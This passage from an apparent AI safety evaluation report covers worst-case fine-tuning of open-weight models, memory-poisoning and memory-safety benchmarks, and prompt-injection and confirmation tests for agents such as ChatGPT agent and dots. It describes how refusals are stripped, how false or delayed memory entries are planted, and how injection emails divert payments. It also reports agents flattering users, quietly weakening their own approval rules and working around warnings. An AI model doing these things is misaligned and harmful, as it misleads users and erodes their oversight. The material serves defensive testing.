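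OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's text before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its tests, but outsiders still can't check how close the model came to the threshold.

### Later releases

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar exercise that Thinking Machines did in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models already offered. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release and found nothing that would meaningfully increase the risk. The company released both models.

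This attack was probably weaker than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but does not describe training the models to be better at biology or hacking. It also published its conclusion without the scores.

*Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that customers could immediately fine-tune Thinking Machines' next model on the company's platform. The company planned to release the weights a week later, after outside safety tests.

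The Chinese developer Z.AI also released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Security partners tested it first, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers, and the weights came last. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, call worst-case fine-tuning a "necessary step" before releasing weights. They mention safety evaluations in their account of GLM-5.3 but don't say whether Z.AI took that step.

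OpenAI has since released gpt-oss-safeguard, open-weight models for classifying content that it fine-tuned from gpt-oss. Cisco points out that anyone can strip the refusals from these models too. The 2025 study covers much of that risk, because an attacker could just as well start from gpt-oss, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's newer closed models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, while the best model in the 2025 comparison could not complete a simulated attack unaided.

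### Which safeguards survive at each level of access

People can get access to a model by sending it prompts, by fine-tuning it on the developer's servers or by downloading its weights.

| Safeguard | Prompts only | Customer fine-tuning | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining | Remains, but users can supply the material in a prompt | Customers may train some of it back in | Anyone may train it back in |
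| Refusals | Remain, though some prompts get past them | Customers can weaken them, and the provider can repair them | Anyone can remove them permanently |
| Screening of training data | Not needed | Remains | Lost |
| Filters on requests and answers | Remain | Remain | Users can switch them off |
| Monitoring and account bans | Remain | Remain | Lost |
| Fixes and withdrawal | Apply to every user | Apply to every tuned model | Reach only those who choose to update |

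Omitting dangerous material from training data may be the most durable safeguard for open weights. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which models never trained on such material resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models whose developers tried to fix them afterwards. OpenAI only halved some datasets, and that much weaker measure may explain why it saw no visible difference.

Open weights also let a skilled, well-funded team remove the safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download, including attackers who couldn't have removed them themselves. On a hosted service, the harmful version stays on the provider's servers, so even if its maker shared access to it, the provider could cut off everyone at once.

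Hosted services vary in how much control they give customers. Thinking Machines, for example, lets customers write their own training loops and choose their own loss function. A provider that allows this can't count on a protection built into the training objective, such as a constraint on the first few words of an answer, because a customer may leave it out. It has to rely more on vetting, filters and tests of the finished model.

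A developer can also limit who uses a closed model, which is impossible once the weights are public. For example, Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI would first offer GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers.

### What a worst-case test tells the reviewer of a fine-tuning service

A customer of an ordinary fine-tuning service has fewer options than the attacker in OpenAI's study, because the customer can use only the training methods on offer, usually with less money and with the provider monitoring the work. If a strong attempt to make a model as dangerous as possible still leaves it well below the danger level, the provider can be fairly confident that missing a harmful training file won't lead to a catastrophe in the areas tested.

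A bad result is close to decisive against releasing a model's weights, because the developer can't add protection later. The provider of a fine-tuning service could still go ahead if its checks were strong enough, but it would know that it was relying on those checks to prevent severe harm.

In the study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the web browser. Customers have removed refusals with a handful of examples, and they can connect a tuned model to a search tool themselves. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that an attacker would need a million-dollar budget to get most of the way to the worst-case result.

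The study is of little use for judging everyday harm. It didn't measure bad medical advice, help with fraud or emergent misalignment, and a model far too weak to help with a weapon can still show all three. Its result also applies only to gpt-oss, so a provider has to repeat the study for each substantially stronger model it lets customers fine-tune.

### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a "high-level consensus" had emerged that marginal risk was the right way to judge open models.

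The argument is strongest when an equally capable model is already available to download. Attackers who can't get the new model can use the existing one instead, so withholding the new one prevents no attacks, and defenders have to prepare for the existing one anyway. Withholding the new model also deprives hospitals of a model they can run on their own computers and safety researchers of one they can examine.

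The choice of comparison model matters a lot. A closed model such as o3 is a poor baseline because its developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models, but gave only gpt-oss the worst-case training. This was cautious in one respect, since it probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was. It also meant that the study didn't measure how dangerous the other open models could become.

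Comparing models test by test can also hide an increase in risk. OpenAI found that on most biology tests some other open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, but no single model was best on every test. A new model could match the best existing score on each test and still be more useful to an attacker than any existing model.

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 45 on a test, the danger level is 60, and developers accept any release that adds no more than two points. After eight releases that each add two points, the best open model scores 61, yet every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

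The baseline can move quickly. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and OpenAI used their scores to help argue that gpt-oss added little. One release can also help produce the next. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including the later Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Gains between releases are sometimes large. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Small a score of 31 on an index of general ability, 18 points more than Inkling-Small.

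Defenders of the argument can reply that one developer's restraint won't stop the others. If a rival will publish a similar model in three months, holding back delays the danger by three months at most. Defenders can also accept a fixed limit, so that a developer releases weights only if the model adds little to what is already available and its worst-case version stays below a set danger level. OpenAI in effect applied both conditions to gpt-oss.

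The ceiling answers the objection as long as developers keep to it, which is hard to verify when the threshold is secret, as METR found. The ceiling will also be harder to maintain once somebody publishes a model above it, because the next developer can again say, correctly, that its own release changes little. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if AI capabilities kept growing at a similar pace.

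Marginal risk is a reasonable test for a single release but a poor rule for a whole industry. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Developers would need to agree on a risk ceiling before any of them reached it, and to review the total increase in risk over several releases as well as the increase from the latest one.

A provider of customer fine-tuning can use the marginal argument for an older model that is no more capable than the open ones, but not for a closed model that is well ahead of them. A hosted service doesn't have to raise the baseline permanently, though, because the provider can shut the service down if the tuned models turn out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested.

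## Testing what an assistant remembers

Adding memory to an assistant leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a test of fine-tuning will not catch a problem with memory. A developer has to test what the assistant stores, when it uses a stored fact in a new conversation, and whether a user can remove it. Researchers published several such tests in 2026, and most of the models they tried did badly.

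### How an entry gets into memory and out again

An assistant usually keeps its memories as text outside the model. In some products the model decides what to store and writes the entry with a memory tool. In others a separate program, called a memory manager, reads the conversation and picks out what to keep. Products also differ in when they write entries. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that can write an entry at any turn and Claude as one that writes at the end of a session. ChatGPT also has a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that combines details from many conversations without being asked, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

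*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to store memory entries. OpenClaw, a program that turns a model into a personal assistant, keeps them in plain text files that the model can edit. Hermes, a similar program, has two small stores of 2,200 and 1,375 characters. Developers can also connect either program to an outside memory system, such as Mem0, which puts each entry in a database, or A-MEM, which has a model add keywords, tags and links to related notes.

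Hermes adds its small stores to the prompt whole at the start of each session. A larger store needs a search. The software turns each entry, and each new request, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. It then compares two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the lists point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. If Rosa, the invented caterer, asks her assistant Juniper to pay for chairs, a note about the chair company's bank account should score high, and the software would add it to the prompt. A note about her daughter's peanut allergy would probably score low, and the software would leave it out.

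Deletion also depends on the design. In OpenClaw the model can change a line in a file, but in Mem0 it has to give the entry's exact identifier. In the version of A-MEM that Chen and colleagues tested, the model could not correct an entry and could delete one only after a search and a confirmation.

### What can go wrong at each step

The assistant may write something false to its memory. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues hid instructions in 700 documents to make an assistant store an invented fact about its user. GPT-5.5 stored the fact in up to 99.8% of attempts. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 entries meant to change its later actions.

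A true entry can also become outdated. Chen and colleagues give the example of a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. If the assistant stores the account details without the date, it may send a July payment to an account that is no longer in use. A letter from an honest supplier could cause the same mistake.

Retrieval can bring up a private fact in the wrong setting. Rosa might tell Juniper one evening that she is behind on a loan, and later find the loan mentioned in a draft email to a supplier. Deleting the entry would be the wrong fix, because it is accurate and she may well want Juniper to remember it.

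An assistant can mistakenly store a one-time exception as a standing permission. On a busy Friday, Rosa tells Juniper to send one email without showing it to her first. If Juniper stores this as "Rosa doesn't need to approve emails", the exception now covers every email. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, treat this as part of a general pattern in which legitimate information becomes unsafe when a system reuses it with more authority or a wider scope than it originally had. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call such memory "silently authoritative".

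A false entry deleted from an assistant's memory may survive in another file or be saved again from the email it came from. The deletion may also remove true entries.

### From a stored entry to its consequence and repair

MemSecBench follows a single false entry through all of these steps. Chen and colleagues wrote 310 cases set in office work, daily life, and code and science. In each case, the assistant first encounters the harmful content during an ordinary task. It then gets a different task that naturally calls for looking up the entry, and the researchers check an outside record, such as a sent message, to see whether any harm followed. Separately, they start from a copy of the same poisoned memory and ask the assistant, in neutral terms, to check its memory for security problems and repair what it finds.

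They ran every case on 24 set-ups, each combining OpenClaw or Hermes with one of four kinds of memory and one of three models. On average, the harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the assistant later recalled it in 76.1%. It acted on the content in 53.7% and caused the specified harm in 50.3%. In a little under half of the cases that ended without the specified harm, the assistant recalled the content but didn't act on it. In about a third, the content didn't stay in memory.

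In the repair results, assistants removed or neutralized the harmful content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they kept all the useful memories in only 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. A developer who counted only removals would miss the cases in which Juniper deletes the memory of the peanut allergy along with the false bank account. Losing the allergy information could be worse than keeping the false account.

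The set-up mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.5 with A-MEM made a clean repair in 93.3% of cases under OpenClaw but in 24.0% under Hermes. A developer therefore can't judge its product's safety from tests of the same model in another developer's software.

These rates are not forecasts for ordinary users, because the researchers made sure that the harmful content reached the assistant and that the later task was related to it. They also ran each case only once per set-up. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged most of the results, although both were among the models tested. Two people who checked 500 of the judgements agreed with about 91% of them.

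### How bad entries add up

Suppose that 1% of an assistant's sessions go wrong because of something harmful in them. Without memory, about 2 sessions in 200 are affected. Now suppose that each of those sessions also stores a harmful entry, which affects every session after it. The chance that session t is affected is then 1 − 0.99^t, which passes one half at session 69. Adding up the chances for all 200 sessions gives the expected number affected:

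Σ (1 − 0.99^t) = 200 − 99 × (1 − 0.99^200) ≈ 114

Regular cleaning lowers the number. If cleaning after every k sessions removes all the harmful entries, the count restarts each time, and the total is (200/k) × [k − 99 × (1 − 0.99^k)].

| Cleaning | Expected sessions affected, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Never | 114 |
| Every 50 sessions | 44 |
| Every 20 sessions | 20 |
| Every 10 sessions | 11 |
| After every session | 2 |

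Real cleaning will miss some entries. The average removal rate in MemSecBench was 86.3%. If a cleaning every 20 sessions catches each entry with that probability, and a missed entry has the same chance of being caught next time, the total rises from 20 to about 25. If the cleaning never recognizes the other 13.7% of entries, the total is about 40. I think the higher figure is the better guide, because a program that runs the same check on the same entry will often make the same mistake.

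The assumption that a bad entry affects every later session is too pessimistic for most products. If each entry came up in only one later session in ten, about 20 sessions would be affected without any cleaning, still ten times as many as without memory. The 1% rate is also invented, so a developer would have to estimate the real rate from a trial.

### Why checking entries as they arrive is not enough

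A developer might prefer to stop bad entries before the assistant stores them. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 1,227 human-reviewed cases. The models answered correctly 94.4% of the time without harmful entries. With harmful entries and no defence, they gave the attacker's intended answer 62.6% of the time.

The researchers distinguished openly harmful entries from two less obvious kinds. Some attacks used several entries that each looked harmless and misled the model only when it read them together. Others used an entry that had no effect until a particular kind of task came up. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim.

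| Kind of attack | No defence | Consistency check before storing | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful entry | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Several entries that mislead together | 51.7% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| An entry that waits for a particular task | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| All cases | 62.6% | 20.1% | 10.7% |

The consistency check worked well on openly harmful entries but let through more of the less obvious ones, because they contained little that was objectionable when they were added. The combined defences also checked for unusual entries and gave less weight to unreliable sources during retrieval. They reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

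Split entries often failed because the search didn't retrieve all the pieces. This happened in 38.6% of cases when entries were checked as they were written. When the search did retrieve every piece, the attack usually worked. Improving the search may therefore make an assistant easier to mislead, so developers should repeat this test after doing so.

Gao and colleagues also found that entries from tools or other AI agents did more damage than entries from the user. That is a concern for assistants like Juniper, which read a lot of email. The 10.7% is probably optimistic, because the test cases were fixed and a real attacker would adapt to the defences. In *Hidden in Memory*, the defences against false entries were "brittle across models and adaptive attacks".

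### Safety habits that loosen without an attacker

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied what happens to an assistant's memory when nobody is attacking it. They wrote 70 routine conversations of 24 turns each, in English and Chinese, and made four more versions of each by adding one malicious message. They ran the resulting 350 conversations in OpenClaw with four models. After each conversation, they compared the assistant's long-term files with the originals and then reset the files.

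They gave every changed file three scores from 0 to 3, for how far the edits weakened the need for approval, widened the use of tools, and let the assistant act with fewer checks. They averaged the three scores, multiplied the average by 1, 2 or 3 depending on how much the file influences later behaviour, and added up the results for all the files. For example, a core memory file with scores of 2, 1 and 3 has an average of 2 and a multiplier of 3, so it would add 6 to the total.

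| Model | Routine conversations | Highest-scoring malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 |

The malicious message added little to the score. Each malicious version contained the whole routine conversation, so most of its score presumably came from that. The riskiest edits were mostly in the memory files, and their wording typically turned a request into a future default or reduced the need for confirmation.

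The study has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations around patterns that the researchers expected to cause trouble, such as "confirmation erosion". Conversations built from 50 real chats scored lower, though still above zero for every model. Second, the score measures what the assistant wrote down, not whether it later skipped an approval. When seven people judged 40 of the edits, the score caught 87% of those that most of them considered risky, but it also often flagged edits that they considered minor.

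Xu and colleagues also tested a defence that reviews each change to the files after a conversation and undoes the risky ones. With three models voting, it cut the scores to 0.14 or less and cost under half a cent per conversation. It missed 4% to 5% of the harmful edits and undid 49% to 61% of the harmless ones, which would make the assistant much less useful to Rosa. The researchers suggest asking the user about doubtful edits instead of undoing them, which would preserve more memories but add to the confirmations that users already have to read.

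### Leaks between topics, and flattery

PersistBench tests for harm from accurate memories. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a list of facts about an invented user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the facts concerned another part of the user's life and did not belong in the answer. Another 200 cases asked for an objective answer and tested whether the model would change it to fit the user's stored beliefs or self-image. The last 100 cases required the stored facts, so a model could not do well overall by ignoring its memory.

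| Model | Leaks between topics | Flattery | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 83.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99.0% | 4.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The first two columns overstate how often a user would see a failure. The researchers used a search program to find cases that made models fail, and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. A model that fails 53% of cases by that measure gives a bad answer between about 22% and 53% of the time. The models are also no longer the newest, and ChatGPT, for example, has since moved to GPT-6.

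Still, memory clearly contributed to both the leaks and the flattery. Replacing each user's facts with those from another case cut the leaks to between a half and a twelfth of their earlier level. Turning memory off reduced flattery substantially, though some remained.

Filtering the memories more strictly reduced leaks but made the models fail more often in cases that needed a memory. When the software passed on only entries with a cosine similarity to the question of at least 0.6, leaks fell from 50% to zero and flattery from 88% to 14%, but failures in cases that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Using a second model to choose the entries had smaller effects. It cut leaks to 31% and raised failures on useful memories from 19% to 27%, but it hardly changed flattery. That makes sense, because a user's opinion about a subject is usually relevant to a question on it, so the model has to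 answer honestly even when it knows the opinion.

PersistBench didn't test assistants that use tools. Juniper sends emails, and a leak in one would reach somebody else rather than just embarrass the user in a private chat.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of things users asked it to remember. A year later it could also refer to all of a user's past chats, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. A newer version writes a summary of the user, which it updates in the background and the user can edit. Depending on the plan and region, memory can now also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A false entry can therefore come from an email the user never opened.

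OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes separate switches for saved memories and past chats. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has also listed the past chats it used for an answer, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. This helps users trace a strange answer to its source. Users can also keep a project's memory separate from everything else, which limits leaks between topics. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that a change to this setting may take a few hours to take effect, so a tester who checks immediately may get a wrong result.

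In a 2026 post, OpenAI said it evaluates ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences, and stays current as time passes. The last aim addresses stale entries, but a system could meet all three and still store false entries, leak private facts, or treat an old remark as permission.

OpenAI was more cautious in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off. The agent could browse the web, run code and read connected accounts. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI disabled memory because of the risk that prompt injections would try to extract data from it, and adds, "We may revisit this in the future."

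I think turning memory off was sensible. The agent resisted many but not all of the prompt injections in OpenAI's tests, and a store of personal facts would have given a successful attacker more to steal. The stated reason covers only theft, but turning memory off also kept attackers from planting false entries for later sessions. It didn't protect the email and files that users had connected, which an attacker might want more than the stored facts.

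The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) list the launch and an extension to Enterprise and Edu plans that August, but don't mention memory being restored. OpenAI's later agents do have memory. Each dot, an always-on agent introduced in September 2026, has a memory that covers both the ChatGPT app and text messages. OpenAI had avoided much the same combination of memory and connected apps 14 months earlier. Better models and safeguards may justify the change, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in the launch note for dots.

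Google added memory to Gemini in November 2024, at first only for paying subscribers on the web, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT*. In PersistBench, the Gemini 3 models were among the best at using helpful memories, but they were also among the worst for flattery. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of all 18 models at using helpful memories and leaked far less than either Gemini model, but it still flattered the user in most cases. These results show why a developer shouldn't take a good recall score as a sign that its memory feature is ready.

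### A test plan for a memory feature

A tester can simulate users who each work with the assistant for about 200 sessions. Most of these users should face no attacker, since ordinary conversations can also cause problems. The rest should encounter harmful content in emails, web pages and shared files, including entries that mislead only in combination or only during a particular task.

The sample size is the number of simulated users, because one user's sessions share a memory and aren't independent. If none of 300 users ends up with a harmful entry, the true rate is probably below 1% of users. That is a much stricter standard than 1% of sessions, which would leave 87% of users with at least one harmful entry by session 200.

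Reviewers should run every user's requests three times: with memory on, with memory that the assistant can read but not change, and with memory off. Comparing the last two runs shows how existing memories affect the answers, and comparing the first two shows what new entries add. Outside testers can approximate this in ChatGPT, because a temporary chat can either use existing memories without adding any or ignore memory. The comparison is imperfect because the version without memory also turns off plugins and custom instructions.

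The delay between saving an entry and running the task that might bring it up has to be realistic. Testers should run that task after 1, 20 and 100 sessions, and move the simulated date forward so that some entries expire. Any background process that rewrites memories has to run as often as it would for a real user, because it may never start if a tester simulates six months in an afternoon.

Some users should ask the assistant to forget things, both by naming an entry and with a vague request such as "forget what I said about money". The tester then looks in every place where the product keeps memories, checks that the useful entries are still there, and continues the test for at least 20 more sessions. The original email or chat should stay in place so the tester can see whether the assistant reads it again and stores the same entry. Chen, Feng and colleagues found little research on whether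 repairs last once an assistant resumes learning, so a developer can't rely on published results here.

The developer should set the pass marks before the first run. The report should give separate rates for false entries, stale entries, leaks, flattery, loosened permissions and failed deletions, along with how often the assistant used a memory it needed. Without this last figure, an assistant that remembers nothing would get a perfect score. The developer has to rerun the tests after a change to the model, the search or the software around them.

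## Testing what an assistant does on a person's behalf

An assistant that can use a person's accounts may send an email or spend money before anyone notices a mistake, so a developer has to test its actions as well as its answers and memory. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent groups the risks by who causes them. An outsider may plant instructions that mislead the assistant, the assistant may make a mistake by itself, or the user may ask for something harmful.

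Each risk needs a different test. For Rosa's assistant Juniper, one tester would write the stranger's email that asks for her invoices. Another would give Juniper an ordinary order for forty chairs and see whether it buys four hundred. A third would pose as Rosa and ask for the home address of a former employee. ChatGPT agent's system card is a good example because OpenAI published scores for all three risks, although the agent is more than a year old and newer models do better.

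### Instructions planted by an outsider

To test for prompt injection, OpenAI put instructions into web pages and counted how often ChatGPT agent ignored them. The agent had a text browser for reading a page's words and a visual browser for viewing the page and clicking on it. OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with two versions of Operator, its earlier browsing agent.

| Attack | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
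|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | – | – |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The visual test cases were probably harder than the text ones, because they came from weaknesses that testers had found during red teaming, while a program generated the text cases. The drop from 99.5% to 95% therefore doesn't show that the visual browser was riskier.

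The last two rows matter most to someone like Rosa. In the first kind of theft, the attacker wants something the agent has already read, such as a booking reference. In the second, the agent has to open her inbox, find the invoices and send them. The longer attack gives the agent more chances to stop, yet it succeeded in a third of cases. The new agent did worse than Operator with o3 on both kinds of theft. A reviewer who looked only at the average of the four scores, 85%, would miss this.

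These scores are for the model without its other safeguards. OpenAI also ran automated monitors and filters, which it could update when it learned of a new attack, and launched the agent with memory switched off. It limited the terminal, where the agent ran code, to downloading images and certain datasets, so a hijacked program would have trouble uploading a stolen file.

OpenAI added watch mode for sensitive sites such as email and banking. From the time the agent opened such a site in the visual browser until the task ended, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This keeps the user at the screen, but the user still has to notice the theft. The card has no score for all these safeguards combined, so readers can't tell how many of the thefts that got past the model would also have got past the other safeguards.

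### Mistakes by the assistant

OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions with effects outside the conversation, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It measured the result as recall:

recall = actions the agent asked about / actions it should have asked about

Overall recall was 91.0%, about the same as Operator's 90.8% with GPT-4o and 92.1% with o3. OpenAI called its figure an underestimate because many of the failures it counted were errors in the test. Among critical actions, recall was 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for financial transactions and permission changes, such as changing who can open a document.

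Even 99.9% leaves room for trouble at scale. If an assistant sends 1,000 high-stakes messages and each has an independent 0.1% chance of going out unconfirmed, the chance of at least one missed confirmation is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

One user might take years to send that many important messages, but if a million users each send one, the agent would fail to ask for confirmation about 1,000 times. These failures may not be independent. If the agent tends to fail to ask in long email threads, a few users will experience several failures and most will experience none.

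The 100% scores are hard to interpret without the number of cases. With a perfect score on 50 transactions, the true failure rate could still be as high as nearly 6%, whereas with 5,000 transactions that upper limit falls below 0.1%.

OpenAI also tested by hand whether the agent would share sensitive data by mistake, for example by typing a personal detail into an online form. The agent passed all eight tasks. By the bound used earlier for fine-tuned models, eight passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%, so a test this small can reveal an obvious fault but can't establish that faults are rare.

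Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary confirmations. An assistant that asked before every click would score 100%, but its user would soon stop reading the questions. A useful report would add the number of confirmations per task and the share that were unnecessary.

### Harmful requests from the user

Because an assistant can act for a user, it has to refuse to look for someone's private address as well as refusing to explain how to find it. ChatGPT agent refused 98.5% of tasks that would have invaded someone's privacy and 97% of banned financial tasks such as gambling. In all ten manual tests, it refused to use highly sensitive personal data in decisions about housing, jobs or credit.

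The agent did worse on high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. It refused 89% of them, while Operator had refused 92% with GPT-4o and 98% with o3. The failure rate was therefore 11%, up from 2% with the o3 version. OpenAI gave no reason for the change. The agent had other safeguards, including watch mode, blocked websites, and automated and human review of how people used it.

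The tests of planted instructions and of harmful requests both include some excellent scores and some weak ones. The weak scores are on data theft and money transfers, where a failure can do the user a lot of harm. This is another reason to set a separate pass mark for each kind of harm.

### What changed with dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, personal AI agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reported that the launch came less than a day after OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

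At first, only Pro subscribers and some businesses could use dots. Sam Altman told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used them. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan and to Europe, and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

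A safeguard like watch mode can't protect someone who is asleep while the assistant works. For dots, OpenAI relies more on limits set in advance and on a second program that checks actions (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).

Each dot has a protected workspace, with its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers. A mistake there can't delete files on the user's laptop, but it can do damage in any account the user has connected.

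Background research is read-only, and a dot has to get approval before it acts on some of what it finds. Reynar relays OpenAI's example of an early tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

Dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords, a feature OpenAI added on 2 December. The user checks the web address and approves the login. The model never sees passwords stored in 1Password, a password manager, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). After the login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

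Hiding the password prevents an attacker from tricking the dot into revealing it, but an attacker who can control the dot doesn't need the password while the session is open. Suppose Rosa approves a login to the chair company's site on Monday to check a delivery date. If the session lasts a week, the dot can still place orders there when a malicious email arrives on Thursday. Testers of sign-ins should therefore plant the attack days after the approval, during a task unrelated to the site. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it.

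Users can also write Custom Rules about what a dot may do by itself. OpenAI gives the dot a confirmation policy that lists when it must stop and ask. Before some actions, a separate model called Auto-review checks the proposed step and can block it.

### New tests and inherited ones

OpenAI reported its tests of dots in an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It had already tested the model for the main card, so it had to decide which of those results still applied. It ran some new tests, repeated some old ones in the software that runs dots or with longer time limits, and carried over the remaining results unchanged.

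| Test | Status for dots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 emails, a third of them attacks | New | No successful attack in 100 runs |
| One attack email, refined after each failure | New | No success in 2,638 attempts |
| Permission or scope changes during a task | New | 45 of 49 passed |
| Several tasks in a row with different limits | New | 8.6% to 19.7% flagged, none severe |
| Misleading hints about what needs doing | New | No misaligned action in 151 tasks |
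| Auto-review's detection of forbidden actions | New set of cases | Good overall, weaker on unclear permission |
| Unintended harm in workplace tasks | Repeated, with harder cases | 0.84% severe |
| Instructions from unknown AI agents | Repeated | Never followed |
| Working around a warning | Repeated with longer time limits | 15.0% to 17.2% |
| Blocking of high-risk cyber requests | Repeated | 87.5%, against 85% in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex |
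| Outside prompt-injection benchmark | Carried over | 8.5% succeeded within 15 attempts |
| Biology and cyber capability | Carried over | As for GPT-6 Astra |

The capability test results can reasonably be reused because dots use the same weights. Prompt-injection scores are less clearly reusable, because an assistant that reads email all night processes far more hostile text than a chatbot does. OpenAI took the same view and ran new attacks.

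### Zero successes in 16,600 attack emails

In the larger email test, each dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, wrote the attacks, which used realistic senders and aimed to make the dot forward mail, reveal private information or divert a payment. GPT-Red had information about the confirmation policy, the task and the dot's tools, which is more than most real attackers would have. OpenAI counted no successes among 16,600 attack emails.

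The bound on the true failure rate depends on what counts as one trial. If every email were independent, the rate would be below 0.02%. But the 166 attacks in a run reach the same dot, which may be more likely to catch later attacks once it has spotted a few. If each run is one trial, 100 clean runs are compatible with failures in up to 3% of runs, which is the safer figure to use.

The test was also easier in one way because attacks made up a third of the inbox, whereas Rosa might get one among thousands of real messages from suppliers. The second test partly addresses this by sending each refined email to a fresh dot that had seen no earlier attacks. None of its 100 separate attempts to develop a working email succeeded either.

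A bigger reservation is that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist attacks from GPT-Red and then tested it with a version of GPT-Red. A model trained this way may resist GPT-Red's attacks better than it resists attacks in general. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security, tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks from its own collection. With 15 attempts at each goal, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's cases covered coding and computer use as well as other tools, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from GPT-Red.

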